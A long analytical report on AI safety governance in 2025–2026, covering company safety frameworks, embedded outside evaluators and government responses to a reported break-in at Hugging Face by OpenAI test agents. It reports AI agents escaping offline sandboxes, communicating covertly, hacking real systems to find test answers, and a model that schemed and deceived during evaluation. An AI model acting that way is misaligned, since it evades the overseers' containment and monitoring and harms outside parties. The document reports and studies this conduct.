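The timing is probably a coincidence. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the work began well before the Pentagon's demand in autumn 2025. The dispute was about military use, which has little to do with a promise to pause training. And a company trying to placate the Pentagon would probably not have publicly refused its terms two days after publishing the rewrite.

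Competition explains more than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon does. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to rivals in their policies. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Gallagher identifies the executive as Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved in the same direction without a comparable dispute with the Pentagon, so something all four companies share is the likelier cause.

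A company has some reason to blame its competitors, since that sounds better than admitting it wanted the money. Karnofsky, however, treats competition as secondary, writing that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws and that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. But most of the flaws he describes would matter much less without competition. A pause would be ruinous mainly because other companies would carry on, and without the threat of ruin, a company would be under much less pressure to conclude that its model is safe.

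Governments still influenced the outcome by not regulating. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt other companies and governments to act. If Congress had required every developer to meet the same safeguards, the argument about careless rivals would have been much weaker, at least among American companies. Tegmark told Axios that the companies are to blame for the lack of broad regulation, because they spent years stalling it and could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism applies more to some developers than others. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, though the bill it later circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws.

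State and European laws did push companies to put their safety policies in writing. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives it a reason to word the framework vaguely. Gallagher thinks this has already happened. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document lists levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed scaling policy stays outside the law. Anthropic says it kept the two separate so that the scaling policy could stay focused on the worst risks and not expand to meet every legal obligation.

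### Fuller documents and safer models

The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just says little about what it does, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. In a few cases, a promise can be compared with what the company did next.

The most encouraging example is Anthropic, whose old policy required stronger protection once the company could no longer rule out that a model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the requirement, its researchers built classifiers, which are separate programs that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic switched on the full set of protections in May 2025.

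Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become so hard to trick on these subjects without the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public promise gave the staff responsible for it the standing to insist. Karnofsky helped to invent these policies and would like them to have worked, but the claim is easier to believe because the same account lists their drawbacks. The policies may have led the company to emphasize preventing the theft of model weights too much and duller security work too little, and Karnofsky doubts whether the classifiers were worth the effort. Some of Anthropic's competitors have since introduced similar classifiers, though possibly for other reasons.

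xAI's experience was very different. In August 2025 it published a framework with an unusually clear limit, according to Gallagher. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Raters have long asked for numerical thresholds of this kind, and this one made the breach obvious, but nobody had the power to stop the release. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. It might have been more honest, or xAI might have trained it until it passed.

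Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations when an update makes a model substantially more capable. In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that more than doubled the previous model's score on a difficult reasoning test. When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the old ones applied, then said it had done additional ones. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation. This suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If Google did run the extra tests, users were no less safe during that week, but nobody outside the company could have known whether it had.

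Better disclosure helped in both cases because it gave The Midas Project published frameworks to compare the releases with. But The Midas Project found the problems after people were already using the models, and neither company withdrew a model as a result. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's reading of its own rule prevailed because OpenAI controlled the release.

Outside auditors could check such claims before a release if companies let them in early enough, but their audits would be of little use if the standards were too easy to meet. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. The auditors promised in the White House accord may face the same problem, since they will assess controls that each company designs for itself.

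## Does expert advice have more effect than public criticism?

Experts who test AI models in private have got companies to repair specific safeguards, once within one working day. Advice from scientific panels to governments is much harder to connect to any decision. But companies choose which experts to let in and negotiate what those experts can publish. The most generous terms so far came after a public scandal, so advice and criticism often contribute to the same change.

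### How advice is supposed to work

Critics usually assume that a government or company knows what it should do and needs a reason to do it. Advisers can help one that doesn't know, by supplying facts and options. For example, a scientist can take an afternoon to explain a danger to a minister who has never heard of it and so can't be shamed into dealing with it.

Advice can also stay private. A company that fixes a fault after a phone call doesn't have to admit the fault existed, and a government that changes a draft law before publishing it doesn't appear to give in to anyone. The kinds of backlash that Terman and Snyder describe mostly depend on other people seeing the criticism.

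In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts influence governments. He described networks of professionals, which he called epistemic communities, whose members share values, a view of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials who face an unfamiliar problem may not know what their country's interests are, so they ask these experts, and the answers shape what the officials want. The experts' influence lasts longer when some of them take jobs in government. Haas studied the Mediterranean, where ecologists and marine scientists helped bring governments together on pollution.

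Officials are at least as uncertain about AI. But AI researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and what would count as evidence of them, so officials can often find an expert whose advice suits them.

### The International AI Safety Report

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on general-purpose AI. This led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote forewords.

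The governments that nominated experts included China, the EU, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States isn't listed, but Americans took part as individuals, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. Nominating an expert committed a government to very little, because the nominees gave only technical feedback and the text doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

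The writers want to help officials with what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part. It also means that the contributors as a whole don't share a policy goal, as Haas's experts do, and that their influence is hard to trace, because there are no recommendations for governments to adopt. Bengio and three of the senior advisers, who founded the dialogues between Chinese and foreign scientists, come closer to Haas's description because they have jointly proposed red lines.

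Narayan called the report "an essential tool for policymakers", and Vaishnaw hoped it would help them shape national strategies, but neither named a decision it had informed.

The September 2026 call for controls on frontier AI allows a rough check on whether governments that took part in the report asked for more. *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, names eleven of the countries that signed. Eight of them are on the list of countries that nominated experts. Britain, France, Japan, India and China are also on the list but didn't sign. Finland and Norway, whose leaders launched the call, are not on it. Taking part in the report is therefore a poor guide to what a government will ask for.

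Governments may also influence the experts. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. A year earlier, the British institute that helps run the report's secretariat had dropped bias from its own work. The two changes may be unrelated, since Bengio and colleagues had full control over the contents and gave other reasons for the narrower scope, including that a UN panel would cover the broader subjects.

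### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made recommendations in a report it published on September 21, 2026, the same day as the foreign leaders' call. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the panel saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that AI agents could become able to understand and get around their developers' safety limits. It wanted several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, though it did not predict that AI would escape control. It said developers should restrict the tools agents can use, record and monitor what agents do, and be able to cut them off if they behave dangerously.

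The panel's report can't have prompted a call that came out on the same day, unless the leaders saw a draft. The White House accord is more likely to reflect the report's influence, since it came eight days later and committed six companies to monitoring their models during training and use. But monitoring is ordinary security practice, and the break-in could also have shown the companies that they needed it. A law that repeated the panel's particular list would be much stronger evidence of influence, though few legislatures could have written one by December.

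Officials could also draw a different lesson from the break-in. That same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the company's management, not a group of AI agents, was responsible. He might well accept all the panel's technical advice and still think no new rules were needed. The panel's members also differed in tone. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, said that stoking fear did little good.

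### What testers got companies to fix

The evidence on companies is better, because a tester can report a specific fault and then check whether it is still there. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two unknown security flaws and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

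The British institute worked with OpenAI from May to August of that year on safeguards against biological misuse. They met about once a week, and the institute's testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its product, its rule enforcement, and how it trained its filters. By the end, the testers needed much more sophisticated methods to get past the safeguards, and developing those methods would probably have triggered a ban.

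After government testers found a way around Anthropic's filters, the company decided to redesign the system to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of just patching that one, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

These cases pass most of the tests for influence. The finding came before the change, the change matched the finding, and the companies gave the finding as their reason. However, both companies wrote their own accounts and published them on the same day, September 12, 2025, when each had an interest in showing that it worked well with governments. Neither account mentions advice that the company rejected or a release that it delayed. Companies also want to fix flaws like these because attackers could use them, so the testers had to supply the information but didn't have to overcome much resistance.

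OpenAI was more open about rejected advice when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and that the company can't take back. To estimate the worst that criminals could do with it, OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous and asked outside experts to review the method. Their advice changed the final procedure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had turned down the others. Few other recipients of advice or criticism have done this, and researchers would benefit a lot if more did.

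In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organization that studies whether models deceive their developers, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's safety documentation. It released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic's own tests had found related faults, so Apollo may only have confirmed what the company already knew.

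In 2026, METR publicly advised Anthropic on its February risk report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work. It then wrote a second version of its review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Such corrections make a company's argument more honest, but they don't necessarily make its models safer.

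### Evaluators move in

Outside testers have usually worked under contracts that limit what they can say. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing. After the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

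Private negotiations were harder. As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Reuters published its story the following week, so it can't have caused that shift, though the reporters' questions might have. More than 200 researchers also signed an open letter demanding independent reviews and protection for the reviewers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

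On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Independent experts can see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners.

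CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

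OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's agreement is the closest in size to METR's agreement with Anthropic, and the table compares the two.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and test results, for four agreed questions |
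| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
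| If the evaluator objects | Can dispute redactions publicly without revealing the content | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

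The other three agreements vary a lot. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this sounds a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to review how OpenAI tests whether its models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves each assessor and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will, however, publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and give its complete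 findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

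California sued OpenAI over the break-in the same week the company announced the agreements, but the lawsuit can't have caused them, because OpenAI had said on October 9 that it was finalizing the contracts. OpenAI linked the assessments to its promises under the White House accord. Altman's September promise was more demanding, and OpenAI has not yet kept it.

### Three dismissals

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees for information that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, which raised the question of whether its employees could safely share such information.

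Tomek Korbak, one of the three, was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it did so verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Mikita Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denied leaking the company's secrets. Jasmine Wang said the dismissals showed everyone at OpenAI that they could lose their jobs for working closely with such groups.

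OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired safety researchers described. They also said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The company declined to give details, saying it keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement.

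OpenAI and the researchers agree that the dispute was at least partly about what the researchers told outsiders, but they disagree about whether that was the real reason for the firings. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying so little. Still, nobody outside the company can check its account without more information. The researchers' account is more detailed, though they too have reputations to protect.

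In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but METR was one of the four assessors the company signed in November.

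The Apollo agreement partly meets the request for clear rules. Employees on the approved list know they can talk to Apollo. But an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something alarming can't discuss it properly with Apollo until OpenAI knows about the conversation. That would be uncomfortable at any company, and must be more so at one that has just fired METR's main contact. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three, its remaining employees can't see the evidence, so many will probably be more careful about what they say.

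On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Anthropic's terms come closer to this than OpenAI's, since Anthropic encourages its employees to treat METR's team like colleagues working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But an employee with bad news to share may care more about being protected from dismissal than about being encouraged to talk.

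### Access or independence

Campaigners such as The Midas Project are free to publish what they find, but they usually do so only after a model is in use. Evaluators inside a company may learn about a problem months earlier, but they work under terms that the company helped to write.

The company also chooses its evaluators, which gives them a reason to be polite. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that critical evaluators can be invited back too, because Anthropic gave METR its deepest access five months after METR had called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But METR had agreed with the report's conclusion, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had called the model dangerous.

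Payment creates a similar problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Transluce declined payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want an official body to check the auditors.

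Protecting secrets can also reduce evaluators' independence. One idea in the autumn negotiations was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would lower the risk of leaks, but an evaluator with only one client would find it harder to walk away from a bad agreement. Anthropic's arrangement avoids this problem by withholding the model's architecture and by keeping METR's embedded team separate from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects.

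A developer can influence a report without having a veto over it. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public information. The researchers said that the main findings stayed the same, and they are better placed to know than anyone outside. But a reader who sees only the final version can't judge how much the change in emphasis mattered.

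Outside testers' right to discuss the limits on their access publicly is almost as valuable as the access itself. If Transluce reports that OpenAI refused a request, or METR disputes a redaction, the public learns where to look, though not what is there. This right also gives companies a reason to take private advice seriously, because an adviser who can explain publicly what went wrong can become a well-informed critic. The testers at the two government institutes need the threat of public criticism less while they report ordinary security flaws, which companies are glad to fix. They would need it if they advised a company to hold back a model that it badly wanted to sell.

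## How do governments and companies differ under the same pressure?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best case for comparing companies and governments because it put both under pressure at the same time. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, changed its practice within days, while the White House took ten weeks to produce an unenforceable accord. But some state officials moved almost as fast as the companies, and California says OpenAI became much less forthcoming once it faced legal demands for answers. The responses depended more on whether someone could compel an actor or undo its decision than on whether the actor was public or private.

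The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI had to answer for its own agents, while governments had to decide how to respond to someone else's.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online, shared information through improvised channels, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unapproved communication (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

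On July 16 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI system without naming the system's owner. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The pressure on OpenAI came mostly from others, and in late July Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives across the industry wanted the company to publish its own account of the incident.

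OpenAI gave its account on August 26, and parts of it were unflattering. An internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much this mattered. OpenAI also found that its latest monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

By then OpenAI had been restricting its own research for weeks. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) had announced strict controls that would slow its work. On August 18 it disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Less disruptive measures could have brought good publicity, which suggests that publicity was not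 OpenAI's only motive.

OpenAI had two possible reasons for the pause. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Fortune reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI might therefore have paused even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face. But in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it had paused training after the break-in to harden its systems. Sam Altman also said the break-in had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The break-in is therefore the better explanation for the pause, while the Critical rating explains why Astra got the strictest safeguards.

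The critics' influence is harder to establish. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company staff. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped to word the statement, so it was not entirely outside pressure. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, whatever their reasons, so OpenAI had cause to worry about losing more.

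OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after saying it was on hold. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient, and said it would release the model soon. In a test modelled on the break-in, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test around a failure it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence about new ones.

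Later that month an agent in training got out of another supposedly offline environment and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but it took more than two hours for anyone to stop the run, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. OpenAI's first pause had been short, but it then paused tool-using training on its most capable models again and abandoned the model involved. By September 29 it had also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

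In the same week that OpenAI disclosed the pause, it announced that it would rewrite the framework that had called for it. It had a decent reason, since the framework covered too little of what models do during training. The new version could be stricter or looser, and OpenAI alone will decide which.

### Why Anthropic said it didn't need to pause

Anthropic said that OpenAI's admission prompted it to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had got into real systems. A rival's disclosure can therefore act as outside pressure too.

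On August 14, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). It argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. The two companies seemed to have swapped roles, because Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public.

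The difference was smaller than it looked. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and stopped outside hacking tests of those models. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, well before the break-in.

The facts partly support Anthropic's argument. Its models didn't break out of containment in the three cases, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the internet connection open. But Anthropic also found that its models would do harm on the real internet to solve a narrow task, and better containment doesn't fix that.

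### What governments did

State attorneys general were the first officials to make a firm demand. On August 3, 13 days after OpenAI's admission, fifteen of them told the company to stop the kind of tests that had led to the hack until it could show it could run them safely. They also wanted it to preserve documents and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had already restricted much of this testing, and later decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

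A month later, five sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California asked developers to negotiate a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Within the federal government, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted differently. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, then signed the voluntary accord of September 29. The FTC, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, had been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since that summer. It sent both companies subpoenas on October 14, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. Each was more than 50 pages long,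 with questions about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable if their hacking tests harm somebody. He also sits on Trump's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more interested in American leadership than in regulation. He can do both jobs because enforcing consumer law doesn't require the administration to accept that AI is dangerous. A company that promises careful testing and doesn't do it may have deceived its customers whether or not AI is dangerous.

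California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month, and sued the company on November 16. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up the profits from its risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

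OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta had also reported incidents. But California had a particular reason to act against OpenAI, because Attorney General Rob Bonta had cleared its restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes, citing Politico.

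The table counts days from OpenAI's admission on July 21.

| Actor | Speed | Precision | Legal force | Durability | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Controls at once; pause disclosed after 28 days | High: named controls and time limits | None from the pause itself | Two weeks; largest run held longer; new pause in September | Safeguards must stay ahead of capabilities |
| Anthropic | Own incidents reported after 9 days; pause disclosed after 41 | High, but disclosed late | None from the pause itself | Several weeks; some work still paused on August 31 | Weak containment and flaws in its models |
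| Fifteen states | 13 days | High: stop these tests | Threat of legal action | Demand with no end date | Imminent risk to their states |
| White House | 70 days | Low: one page | None | Deadlines in December and January | Companies are responsible for their own technology |
| FTC | Probe that summer; subpoenas after 85 days | High on documents; no demand yet to change practice | Companies must answer | Continuing | Possible harm to consumers |
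| California | Suit after 118 days | High on allegations; remedy up to a judge | A court can impose changes | Until a judgment or settlement | Danger to the public, and deception |

### What each depends on

OpenAI could move quickly because it owned the computers and needed no vote to switch them off. It also had customers, employees and investors to reassure, and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. But being a company didn't make OpenAI act quickly while the problem was still private. Its staff had seen warning signs in May, and nobody acted on them for weeks.

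OpenAI also responded more slowly to legal demands than to public opinion. It published a detailed timeline of the break-in, including excerpts from its agents' reasoning. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to California's complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. No court has tested this claim. If it's accurate, OpenAI was open only about what it chose to disclose, as a company's lawyers would usually advise when a lawsuit is likely.

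Companies can also take back a promise quickly, because they usually write the rule and decide when it applies. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is an exception, because OpenAI can't withdraw from it alone. Governments can be just as changeable, as when Trump revoked Biden's AI policies. Officials' orders and company policies are easy to withdraw, while contracts and statutes bind those subject to them.

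Trump refused to slow AI development despite public concern about its pace. In a poll cited by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trump's fear of losing to China explains his refusal better than public opinion does. State attorneys general don't have to compete with China, which may be why fifteen of them, all from states Trump won in 2024, made demands that he never made.

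Money doesn't explain the differences between governments either. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state depends on these companies far more than Iowa does, yet it took the strongest legal action. Perhaps Attorney General Bonta doubts that OpenAI would leave over a lawsuit. His office also exists to enforce the law, whereas a governor who has to balance the budget might have hesitated more.

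Governments can refuse outside scrutiny by invoking sovereignty, as Trump did at the UN. A company can't refuse a subpoena this way, though it can delay and redact. But governments don't always refuse scrutiny. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute publicly reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute is the closest government counterpart to OpenAI in this episode, and it behaved much as OpenAI did.

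### When rivals agree to slow down

Two governments can sign a treaty to slow AI development, but two companies that make the same agreement may be breaking the law. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company in federal court. They argue that companies that agree to develop AI more slowly than they would under competition leave customers with a worse product for the same price (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

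The plaintiffs cite Dario Amodei's September 12 essay, the supportive replies from the other companies' leaders that day, and the July staff statement, which some high-ranking employees had signed. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). They object only to the companies deciding among themselves to slow down.

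The lawsuit's evidence looks thin, because publicly agreeing that a slowdown would be good is not obviously a deal to carry one out. But the legal worry is real, and Amodei had raised it when he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting on safety standards.

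The lawsuit also shows how little the state lawmakers could offer developers. On September 3 they urged developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, but they could not exempt anyone from federal antitrust law. Fifteen days later the plaintiffs asked a court to treat something much vaguer than such a framework as illegal. Even if the case fails, the companies' lawyers now have a reason to keep talks about pacing short and general.

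### The competitor who doesn't join

A developer that slows down alone may only hand the lead to careless rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for weakening its promise to pause. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how, under competition, ethics staff can keep their titles and policies but be unable to stop a release because of short deadlines and unclear authority. The study relies on public documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so it can't show how these companies made particular decisions. OpenAI's failure to catch warning signs in May looks like an example of this, though poor communication could explain it without any competition.

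The August pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI announced one four days after its main rival said it didn't need to pause. But the pauses lasted weeks, and much of the work resumed before either company could have lost many customers. A delay of several months, with a rival catching up, would be a much harder test of whether a company can slow down alone. One AI analyst told Axios that if Anthropic didn't pause while the others did, it would most likely reach human-level AI first. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions made one at a time.

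Like companies, governments face foreign rivals that may not accept the same limits. But Congress could bind every American developer, including any that refused to join a voluntary plan.

### When companies ask for rules

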